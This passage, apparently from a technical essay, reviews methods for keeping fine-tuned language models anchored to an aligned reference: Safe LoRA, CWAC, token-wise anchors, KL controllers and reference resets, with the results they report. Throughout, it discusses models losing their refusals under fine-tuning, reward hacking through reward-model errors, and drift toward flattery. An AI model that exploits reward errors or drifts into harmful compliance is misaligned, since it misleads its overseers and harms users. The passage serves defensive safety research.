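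A LoRA version of WSR-Tune avoided most of the accuracy loss from Safe LoRA. On news classification it reached 93.3% accuracy, but it failed to refuse 8.0% of harmful requests, which made it no safer than plain LoRA. In the setting from the last row of the Safe LoRA table, it matched Safe LoRA's safety, with 10.4% of harmful requests unrefused, and raised accuracy to 59.3%.

### Holding weights and activations together

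The method of Peng and colleagues, called CWAC, also starts from harmful prompts that the aligned model refuses. For one weight matrix in each layer, they collect the inputs X that these prompts produce. An update ΔW leaves the matrix's outputs on those inputs unchanged if

ΔW X = 0.

To approximate this, they find the directions in which X hardly varies, build a projection Π onto them, and multiply each gradient by Π during training. Training can then change the weights' response only to inputs that harmful prompts rarely produce.

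This is nearly the reverse of Safe LoRA, which keeps the part of an update that lies along the alignment directions. CWAC blocks little learning, perhaps because its constraint leaves most input dimensions free. The matrix takes 11,008-dimensional inputs in Llama-2-7B, so if each of 2,000 prompts contributes one input, the constraint covers at most 2,000 of those dimensions.

The activation constraint uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, few of them active at once. Peng and colleagues train it on about 100 million tokens, 70% of them from harmful prompts that the model refuses. During fine-tuning, they add a penalty to the loss equal to λ times the squared change in these features on harmful prompts. This method takes the most work to set up because it needs the autoencoder.

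These are the results for Llama-2-7B on an easy task and a harder one. SPPFT, another baseline, protects a block of "safety layers":

| Method | Film reviews, accuracy | Film reviews, harmful | School maths, accuracy | School maths, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 59.9% | 70.8% | 52.2% |
| Lisa | 93.5% | 38.6% | 34.3% | 26.3% |
| SPPFT | 93.0% | 32.5% | 38.3% | 25.6% |
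| CWAC | 95.4% | 9.9% | 72.6% | 12.5% |

Protecting whole layers lowered maths performance almost as much as Lisa did, presumably because the model also relies heavily on those layers to solve problems. CWAC did not lower performance on either task, and averaged over three tasks it had the lowest harmful-answer rate on all four models tested. I would be somewhat cautious about the size of the advantage. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 70.8% on school maths here, while Kim and colleagues got 41.2% from a chat model of the same size, so the two sets of results are hard to compare.

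### The first words of an answer

Refusals usually begin with a stock phrase. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests, but starting its answers with "I cannot" lowered that rate to 16.4%. Much of the difference between the aligned and unaligned models therefore lies in the first few tokens.

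This may explain how harmless data can damage safety. Chat models tend to begin ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while task examples often begin with the answer itself, so training produces much larger gradients at the first few tokens than at later ones. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting large updates also disturb the refusal phrases. When a model was trained on database queries, its harmful-answer rate rose from 1.5% to 13.6% in the first ten steps and was 14.9% after more than 600.

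Their anchor multiplies the ordinary gradient for the token at position t by

2 / (1 + (p/p₀)^βₜ),

where p is the model's current probability for the training token and p₀ is the reference model's. The factor is 1 at the start and falls as p rises above p₀. Once p is ten times p₀, the factor is 0.02 for β = 2 and 0.89 for β = 0.1. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The method needs no safety data, just the reference model's probabilities for the training answers.

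They also tried the same β at every position, which gives an unusually direct comparison between selective and uniform anchoring:

| Anchor | Summaries, harmful | Summaries, score | Queries, harmful | Queries, score | Maths, harmful | Maths, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 51.7 | 15.4% | 99.1 | 3.3% | 41.7% |
| Selective | 3.2% | 50.1 | 3.2% | 98.5 | 2.0% | 37.4% |
| Uniform, β = 0.1 | 3.9% | 51.7 | 3.3% | 99.1 | 4.0% | 39.4% |
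| Uniform, β = 0.5 | 3.5% | 49.8 | 2.2% | 98.6 | 1.5% | 34.8% |
| Uniform, β = 2 | 2.4% | 42.5 | 2.6% | 92.6 | 2.0% | 2.1% |

On this harmless data, the weak uniform anchor was about as safe as the selective one and learned slightly more. The strong uniform anchor left maths accuracy far below its pre-training level of 25.5%. The selective anchor helped most when the training data were harmful. The model then gave harmful answers to 4.6% of requests with the selective anchor, 86.2% with the weak uniform anchor and 7.2% with a uniform β of 0.5.

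The anchored runs also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Since most of the damage from harmless data happens in those steps, the lower learning rate may explain some of the improvement.

### Doubtful rewards

Reinforcement learning can also be selective by discounting the rewards that seem least reliable. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such method, SignCert-PO.

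As in GRPO, an answer's advantage A is its reward-model score minus the group average. Training makes the answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, so an error that flips the sign pushes the model the wrong way. The reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of internal features h. The smallest change in those weights that would flip the sign of A is

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

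where h̄ is the group's average feature vector. SignCert-PO multiplies each answer's update by 1 − ε/Δ. With ε = 0.05, an answer with A = 0.2 and a feature distance of 2 has Δ = 0.1, which halves its update. At the same distance, an answer with A = 0.06 has Δ = 0.03 and a multiplier of −0.67, so training pushes its probability in the opposite direction. The researchers set ε so that a chosen fraction of the answers in each batch get negative multipliers.

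The method uses only the reward model and the answers it already scores. In bias-variance terms, it gives less weight to noisy observations, whereas an anchor pulls the final estimate toward a prior.

Ono and colleagues compared SignCert-PO with ordinary reinforcement learning at three strengths of KL penalty (β), training a small Pythia model to write summaries. They scored the summaries with a larger reward model that they hadn't used in training. With β = 0.001, quality collapsed under both methods. With 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better. At 0.01, its summaries scored higher than human-written ones 60.0% of the time, compared with 21.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 15.7% for the model before reinforcement learning. SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six combinations of model and task.

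This shows that the method improves on a weak KL penalty alone but still needs the penalty. The sweep stops at a β of 0.01, so it doesn't show whether the method beats a well-chosen penalty. At that strength, ordinary training reached its best true quality at a KL of about 100 and then got worse, so a larger β might well have helped. The experiment also measures summary quality, and a model can write better summaries while its values drift.

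### Is safety separable?

Methods that anchor particular weights or directions assume that safety depends on a limited part of the model, and that the model can learn the task without changing that part. Ponkshe and colleagues found that removing alignment directions from an update lowered both harmfulness and maths accuracy, and they ran three further tests of this assumption.

They first kept only the part of an update that lay along the main alignment directions. This made training more effective than keeping the same amount along random directions, both for maths and for harmful answers. They conclude that any change along the main alignment directions has a large effect. The difference was sometimes small. With 75% of the directions kept, a Llama model's harm score was 3.66 out of 5 for the main directions and about 3.55 for random ones. If the main alignment directions carry both skills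 and harm, Safe LoRA's preference for them has no obvious justification.

They then compared the updates from safety training, harmful training and maths training. If safety had its own region of the weights, the safety and harmful updates should overlap most, since they change the same behaviour in opposite directions. Their overlap was never the largest, and it was sometimes the smallest. In the last test, harmful and harmless prompts produced activations in overlapping regions.

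The best evidence on the other side comes from repairing models after training. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, take the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones, which gives a "refusal direction" r. They find r in the original aligned model and strengthen it in one layer of the fine-tuned model:

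W′ = W + α r rᵀΠW.

Here Π projects onto the output directions most active on harmful prompts, so the change should have little effect on harmless ones. In a Gemma model fine-tuned on finance, the rate of harmful answers to finance requests fell from 71.8% to 7.0%. In a medical version, it fell from 20.0% to 5.4%, with no change in medical accuracy. Refusals of harmless requests rose by at most 1.3 percentage points in any of the five models tested. SafeMERGE, the layer-wise averaging method, raised these refusals by an average of 15 points.

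The repair was less complete for Llama-2. One automated attack still succeeded 43% of the time against the version fine-tuned on law, down from 66%, and 47% of the time against the version fine-tuned on finance, down from 62%. Chhabra and colleagues also tuned the strength and the rank of Π separately for each model.

These findings are more compatible than they look. Ponkshe and colleagues mostly examined broad sets of directions taken from weight changes, which include everything the training taught. Chhabra and colleagues looked for a single direction that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. Strengthening that direction can restore refusals even if fine-tuning weakened them through changes spread across the network. Chhabra and colleagues found that most of the loss in the refusal signal came from layers before the one they edited, so a successful repair doesn't show that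 freezing a few directions in advance would have prevented the damage.

Kim and colleagues measured the overlap more directly, on examples they hadn't used to choose what to freeze. The directions that WSR-Tune protects carried 53.0% of the squared activation on safety examples and 35.9% on maths problems. Protecting the same number of ordinary weights gave 32.1% and 28.7%. Protecting directions instead of weights therefore raises the ratio of safety to maths activation from 1.12 to 1.48, which is useful but still leaves a lot of overlap. I think the premise is partly true for refusals, provided the developer finds the directions by running harmful prompts through the model. Comparing aligned and base weights is a poor way to find them.

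### Values outside the safety data

Selective anchoring can help a lot when the task is demanding. On school maths, WSR-Tune and CWAC kept most or all of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning, while Lisa lost about half of it or more. The potential gain is much smaller on easy tasks, or when the data is harmless and the alternative is a weak uniform anchor.

But these papers measure the safety gain by how models respond to harmful requests, and WSR-Tune and CWAC also use such requests to decide what to protect. If honesty depends on other directions, WSR-Tune leaves them among the 90% of coefficients that train freely. A uniform anchor at least resists changes that nobody thought to measure. In the two-coordinate example, a second value the developer overlooked would keep about 89% of its squared drift under separate strengths, but only 18% under the best shared strength.

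The token-wise anchor has a similar gap. The first few words of an answer often determine whether the model refuses, but flattery and invented sources can appear anywhere in the answer, and β is only 0.1 after the first five tokens. In a reasoning model, those five tokens may be part of the reasoning rather than the reply.

Betley and colleagues showed with their insecure-code models that passing a refusal test is weak evidence that other values are intact. A developer could expand the safety data used by WSR-Tune or CWAC with prompts that test honesty or acceptance of oversight, but each addition would leave less of the network free to learn, and the list would never be complete. A safer design would combine a strong selective anchor with a weak uniform one, so that overlooked values get some protection. Qi and colleagues' schedule already has this form, with a small β on every later token,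 but they tested its safety only on harmful requests.

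## Setting the strength and updating the reference

The formulas for the best strength depend on quantities that nobody knows in advance, such as the distance from the reference to the truth. Developers therefore choose the strength by experiment, and their choice depends on what they measure. Developers who train the same model repeatedly must also decide whether to keep the reference fixed.

### A tuning procedure

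It helps to fix the task target before seeing any results, because afterwards it is tempting to adjust the target to suit a favourite version. A workable procedure is:

1. Set the lowest acceptable task score.
2. Train without an anchor, then at several strengths, each about three times the last.
3. Measure the task score and value drift of every version on held-out prompts, which appear in neither the training data nor the penalty.
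4. Plot drift against task score. Among the versions that reach the target, choose the one with the least drift, then test it on prompts that played no part in the choice.

The task target serves the same purpose as the weight m in the two-coordinate model. In the sweep by Kaczér and colleagues, a developer who required 95% of the unanchored score on the trained subject would have chosen λ = 0.03 for both code and medical advice. At that strength, 10.3% of the medical model's general answers were still misaligned. If that is too high, no strength in the sweep meets both requirements, and the developer has to accept a lower task score or try a different kind of anchor.

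The range of strengths tested should be wide. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports OpenAI's sweep for InstructGPT, in which people rated the answers poorly when the KL coefficient was 0 and when it was 2. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02, about a hundred times smaller than the upper end.

### Why one score is not enough

Choosing the strength of the pull by task score alone usually makes it too weak, as in the two-coordinate model, because the score doesn't fall when values drift.

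In *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted robot-control models by training a small network to choose the random noise from which a frozen model generates its movements. The variant with the highest average success rate in simulation (83.5%) could move this noise far from its original distribution. That did no visible harm in simulation, but on real robots it was associated with unsafe motions and emergency stops. The researchers recommend a different variant for real robots, even though it succeeded less often in simulation (79.1%).

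Adding a single safety test helps, but a developer who uses it to choose the anchoring strength will partly select for luck. Suppose ten strengths all have a true harmful-answer rate of 5%, and the developer tests each on 200 prompts. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the ten measured rates will average about 2.8%. The last step of the procedure therefore needs fresh prompts.

Fresh prompts from the same test don't help if the test is misleading. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, using four LoRA settings and saving a version after each of five passes. They tested these versions on 1,840 harmful requests from four collections. Harmfulness peaked early, but the final result varied by model. The smallest Llama became less safe on average, while a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which initially gave 27.0% harmful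 answers, became safer.

The conclusion could also depend on the collection. After training on school maths, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was much less harmful than before on SORRY-Bench, one of the four collections, but more harmful on a set of requests with clearly harmful intent. A developer who tuned against SORRY-Bench alone would have concluded that the maths training made the model safer.

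Two automatic judges, one for unsafe content and one for compliance with the request, could also disagree. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, because a model can answer a harmful request safely without refusing it. For the smallest Llama, harmfulness fell from the first pass over a general instruction set to the last, while compliance rose.

After training on multiple-choice science questions, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 86.9% accuracy, and the judge rated 48.7% of its answers to harmful requests as unsafe. Some of this apparent harm came from meaningless one-letter replies. Stronger anchoring would have lowered the unsafe rate by restoring ordinary sentences, and a developer could easily mistake that drop for an improvement in the model's values.

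Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring how improbable the answers are under a separate language model, to help identify nonsense. They also suggest rewriting the safety questions in the format of the fine-tuning task. Both checks need little compute compared with training, and the second might also reveal the kind of conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found.

### Comparing methods at equal task performance

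An anchor that prevents all learning has no drift, so a low drift score means little without the task score. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' results for Safe LoRA on the 8-billion-parameter Llama show how much this matters. They report the most accurate version with plain LoRA, and two versions with Safe LoRA, one chosen for safety and one for accuracy. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of harmful answers:

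| Task | Plain LoRA | Safe LoRA, safest version | Safe LoRA, most accurate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 68.5%, 6.9% | 49.7%, 2.5% | 67.8%, 3.2% |
| Science with reasoning | 74.1%, 3.6% | 67.7%, 3.3% | 69.9%, 6.7% |
| Multiple-choice science | 85.6%, 6.5% | 82.8%, 1.8% | 85.6%, 5.2% |
| Yes/no questions | 90.8%, 7.8% | 90.4%, 7.1% | 90.7%, 10.0% |

The safest versions of Safe LoRA reduced harm on every task, but the one for school maths lost 19 points of accuracy. Another version avoided most of that loss, with nearly the same accuracy as plain LoRA and less than half the harm. On science with reasoning, every version trailed plain LoRA by more than 4 points of accuracy, and the most accurate one was also more harmful. On the yes/no task, some versions differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy but 3 points in harm, so choosing by accuracy alone leaves the amount of harm almost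 to chance.

Developers should compare methods at the same task score. For each method, they can sweep the anchoring strength, find the versions that score just above and just below the target, and interpolate between them to estimate the drift at the target. If a method can't reach the target at any strength, they should report that too. Every method should also get the same number of attempts, because the best of twenty noisy safety scores will look better than a single score.

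### Controllers that hold the KL near a target

A sweep compares coefficients, but the same coefficient can have different effects. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that models trained with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended up at quite different KL divergences from the reference. They therefore adjusted β during some runs to keep the divergence near a target:

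error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

β ← β × (1 + 0.1 × error).

In one experiment, the target KL was 8 nats for a continuation of 24 tokens. If the actual KL is 12 nats, the error is 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At that rate, β doubles after about 35 updates. If the KL is below the target, β falls.

Newer controllers react faster. *Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, adjusts β according to the current error, its running total and its latest change. The target is 0.15 per token, with an acceptable range of 0.10 to 0.20.

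Controllers make runs easier to compare, but developers still have to choose the target KL. Sabbaghi and colleagues chose theirs using a plot of helpfulness against KL over many fine-tuning settings. Helpfulness nearly collapsed at around 0.3 nats per token in all their models, so they used 0.3 as their main budget. Safety also declined as KL grew, so for a developer who cares about the model's values, 0.3 is an upper limit rather than a good target.

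These targets are also far too loose to guarantee anything about rare behaviour. Under the event bound, 8 nats allows a behaviour that the reference shows once in 3,000 responses to appear in every response from the model. A 100-token answer at 0.15 nats per token already totals 15 nats.

A fixed KL target also doesn't account for how far the model must move from the reference to learn the task. If the reference already succeeds half the time, full accuracy requires 0.69 nats. With a target of 2 nats, the controller keeps lowering β, which removes the restraint on exploiting errors in the reward. If the reference succeeds 1% of the time, full accuracy requires 4.6 nats, and the same controller prevents the model from moving that far. A controller that raises β when the KL exceeds the target, but never lowers β below a chosen minimum, would avoid the first problem.

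Controllers can also destabilise training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the reward began to fall partway through a run with adaptive KL control, because the model had moved so far from the reference that the penalty outweighed the reward. Without the control, both the reward and the KL ended up higher.

### Different strengths for different examples

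Some methods vary the strength between examples. The pass@k objective, for instance, rewards a model if at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that, at the optimum, using this objective is the same as giving each prompt its own KL coefficient. If the trained model's success rate on a prompt is a, differentiating the objective gives a coefficient of

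β / [k(1 − a)^(k−1)].

With k = 8, the effective strength of the pull toward the reference is about a quarter of β on a problem the model solves 10% of the time and 16 times β on one it solves half the time. The pull is therefore weaker on problems where the model has more to learn.

DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, has no explicit KL penalty, but its β has a similar role. Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, adjusts β with two feedback loops. A fast loop raises β temporarily on batches where the model is uncertain which answer is better, and a slow loop adjusts it according to a smoothed measurement of the KL.

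Chai describes a high β as causing *more* drift from the reference, the reverse of the usual account. Both descriptions can be correct, at different stages of training. Let Δ be how much training has raised the log-probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, compared with the reference. The DPO loss for the pair is log(1 + exp(−βΔ)), and the force pushing Δ upward is

β / (1 + exp(βΔ)).

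At the start, Δ is zero and the force is β/2, so the force is five times as large with β = 0.5 as with β = 0.1. At Δ = 10, it is 0.003 with β = 0.5 and 0.027 with β = 0.1. If people prefer the better answer 90% of the time, ideal training stops at Δ = 2.2/β, which is 4.4 for β = 0.5 and 22 for β = 0.1. A high β can therefore make the model move faster at first but stop closer to the reference. Optimisers that rescale the gradient, such as Adam, weaken the effect on early speed.

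Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) go further in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* by setting the KL coefficient β for each preference pair. They estimate how the model would treat the pair if β were slightly higher or lower, then use one of these values or keep the current one. The average of the chosen values over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step.

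These methods optimise how well the model learns preferences or solves problems, and none of them measures value drift. A developer can use them to help the model learn more within a given KL divergence, but still needs separate tests to decide how large that divergence should be.

### Previewing strengths without retraining

A sweep of β normally requires a training run for each value. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, avoid most of this cost by mixing the outputs of two models. At the optimum, the trained model is proportional to p₀ exp(r/β), so dividing its probabilities by p₀ recovers exp(r/β), up to a constant. Raising this ratio to a power γ gives

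p₀ × (p/p₀)^γ ∝ p₀ exp(γr/β),

which is the optimum for a coefficient of β/γ. With γ = 0.5 the mixture previews twice the original β, and with γ = 2 it previews half.

If the reference gives an answer once in 1,000 attempts and that answer earns a reward of 1, ideal training with β = 0.1 raises its probability to 96%. Mixing the trained model with the reference at γ = 0.5 lowers it to 13%, the same probability that ideal training with β = 0.2 would give.

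In practice, the mixing happens one token at a time. Both models score every possible next token, and the program adds γ times the trained model's scores to 1 − γ times the reference's before choosing a token. This only approximates the formula, which applies to whole responses.

In a summarization test, Liu and colleagues trained one model with β = 0.1 and used mixtures to preview coefficients from 0.2 down to 0.01. The mixtures generally performed like separately retrained models, even when γ was above 1, and both showed that the original β had been too strong. But in a task that required rewriting arguments without adding anything, a γ of 5 produced copied sentences and stray characters.

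Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Liu and colleagues suggest using mixtures to find promising strengths, then retraining only at those. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead trains a single model to reproduce the mixture.

In this experiment, the reference was a model before alignment, so pulling toward it made answers less safe. With γ = 0, a chat model explained how to make a fake credit card, and with γ = 1 it advised against making one. When the reference is the aligned model instead, a smaller γ should make answers safer.

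But a preview may exaggerate how safe a retrained model would be. Mixing pulls the outputs toward the reference on every prompt, including harmful requests, whereas a stronger penalty during training acts directly only on the training prompts. A developer who deploys the mixture itself does get the extra protection. The formula applies only to reverse-KL penalties in reinforcement learning. For a forward-KL penalty in supervised training, the matching preview would average the two models' probabilities, with weight w = λ/(1 + λ) on the reference.

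### When the reference is wrong

An anchor preserves the reference model's mistakes along with its values. Suppose the reference gives an outdated answer 99% of the time and the correct one 1% of the time, and training rewards only the correct one. Ideal training raises the correct answer's share to over 99% with β = 0.1, but only to 7% with β = 0.5. If the reward is the same for both answers, the outdated one stays at 99% whatever β is.

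The usual measurements can miss flaws inherited from the reference, because a model that keeps all of the reference's flattery shows no drift. Elcock and colleagues found that a KL penalty can also undo improvements. A developer should therefore score both models against a written standard of good behaviour and check whether each change is for better or worse.

If the reference has a known fault, the simplest remedy is to correct it before anchoring to it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did something similar with an image generator in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*. Such models produce much better pictures with guidance, a technique that makes the image follow the prompt more closely. Anchoring strongly to the unguided model could pull the fine-tuned model toward poor images, so the researchers used the guided version as the reference.

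A developer can also anchor only to the reference's good answers. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) samples answers from the reference, checks them automatically and bases the penalty only on the correct ones. This works for maths and code, but there is no comparable checker for honesty or restraint, so a developer would need people or another model to judge those answers.

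### Resetting the reference

Some recipes replace the reference during training. In a reference reset, the current model becomes the new reference after a set number of steps, and training continues with the same β. If each stage reaches its optimum, stage k ends at

p_k ∝ p_(k−1) exp(r/β) ∝ p₀ exp(kr/β).

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is also the optimum of a single run with coefficient β/k. Resetting the reference should therefore have no advantage over using a weaker penalty.

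Their experiments disagreed. They trained models to summarise online posts, using one reward model for training and a larger one as the "true" reward. With resets and β = 0.3, the training reward after 1,200 steps was about the same as in a run with β = 0.06 and no resets, as the formula predicts. But the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The table gives how often the larger reward model preferred each model's summaries to the reference summaries, with β tuned for both methods:

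| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The researchers also kept the original reference and lowered β to β/k at stage k, which has the same optimum as resetting the reference at every stage. This improved on a constant β but did not match resets. They argue that the difference comes from the path training takes. After each reset, the reward climbs quickly and then levels off. If training continues, the model settles into a flatter region, where small changes in the weights barely affect the reward. The next stage starts from that region, and the penalty keeps the model near it. High rewards on narrow peaks are more likely to be errors in the reward model, and in their runs the reward model became more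 accurate as the region became flatter.

The advantage of resets may not be general. On a dataset of everyday instructions, resets scored 0.5 points higher than an ordinary KL penalty for the smallest of three models, but 0.5 and 3.6 points lower for the other two. Penalising steep gradients directly, without a reference model, did better than both.

For preserving values, the theoretical result matters more than the experimental one, because it shows how quickly the original anchor fades. Suppose a bad behaviour earns a reward of 1, the alternative earns 0, and the original reference shows the behaviour once in a million responses. With β = 0.3 at every stage, the optimum is:

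| Stage | Equivalent β in a single run | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.003% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.08% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.075 | 38% |
| 5 | 0.06 | 95% |

Tests after the second stage would probably miss the behaviour, but by the fourth stage it is common. Ackermann and colleagues measured only answer quality, so their experiments don't show whether the flatter regions would prevent this.

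A moving average is a more gradual form of reset. After each round, the developer replaces the reference weights with η times the old reference weights plus (1 − η) times the current model's weights. If the model moves steadily, the reference lags it by η/(1 − η) rounds, or nine rounds when η = 0.9. As with Lisa's proximal term, the penalty then limits how fast the model moves but not how far it moves in total.

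Zhu and colleagues used a reference that was updated during training to teach their image generator to draw legible text. When the reference followed the model quickly, the model learned faster, but its KL from the original model became unstable and the images collapsed into plain text on flat backgrounds. They solved this by updating the reference more slowly and adding a second penalty toward a fixed reference. They also made this second penalty stronger for images with high rewards, where the model is most likely to be exploiting the reward.

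In principle, combining a moving reference with a fixed one suits language models too. The moving reference can stabilize training while the fixed one preserves the model's values, and a developer can set the strength of each separately. *Elastic Reset*, an earlier method that Ackermann and colleagues describe, also keeps the model tied to its starting point. It periodically replaces the current model with a running average of its weights, then restarts that average from the original model.

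### Drift over repeated adaptations

The same problem arises when a company fine-tunes its model every month and anchors each version to the last. Each update may look negligible, but if the updates all push in the same direction, the model's KL divergence from the original grows faster than the sum of the monthly divergences.

For a small change Δθ in the weights, the Fisher formula gives a KL divergence of about ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ. After K identical changes the total displacement is KΔθ, so the divergence from the original model is

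½ (KΔθ)ᵀF(KΔθ) = K² × ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ.

The total is K² times the divergence of one step. If the changes are in unrelated directions, the cross terms average zero and the total is only about K times as large:

| Updates of 0.01 nats each | Total, same direction | Total, unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.2 |

By the event bound, a behaviour that the original model shows in 0.1% of responses can reach at most 0.8% after one such update and 22% after ten in the same direction. To keep the total within 0.1 nats over those ten updates, each would have to stay within 0.001 nats. Updates are most likely to go in the same direction when training repeatedly uses similar data or a reward with the same flaw.

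KL can grow even faster for rare behaviour, where the quadratic formula underestimates it. Raising the log-odds of a one-in-a-thousand behaviour by 1 produces a KL of 0.001 nats, while raising them by 5 produces 0.51 nats. That is about 500 times as much, rather than the 25 times given by the quadratic formula.

A company should therefore keep the original aligned weights and compare every new version with them on the same value tests. It can still use a newer version as the training reference once that version has passed the full set of tests. If the total drift grows too large, averaging the current weights with the original ones may remove some of it without repeating all the training.
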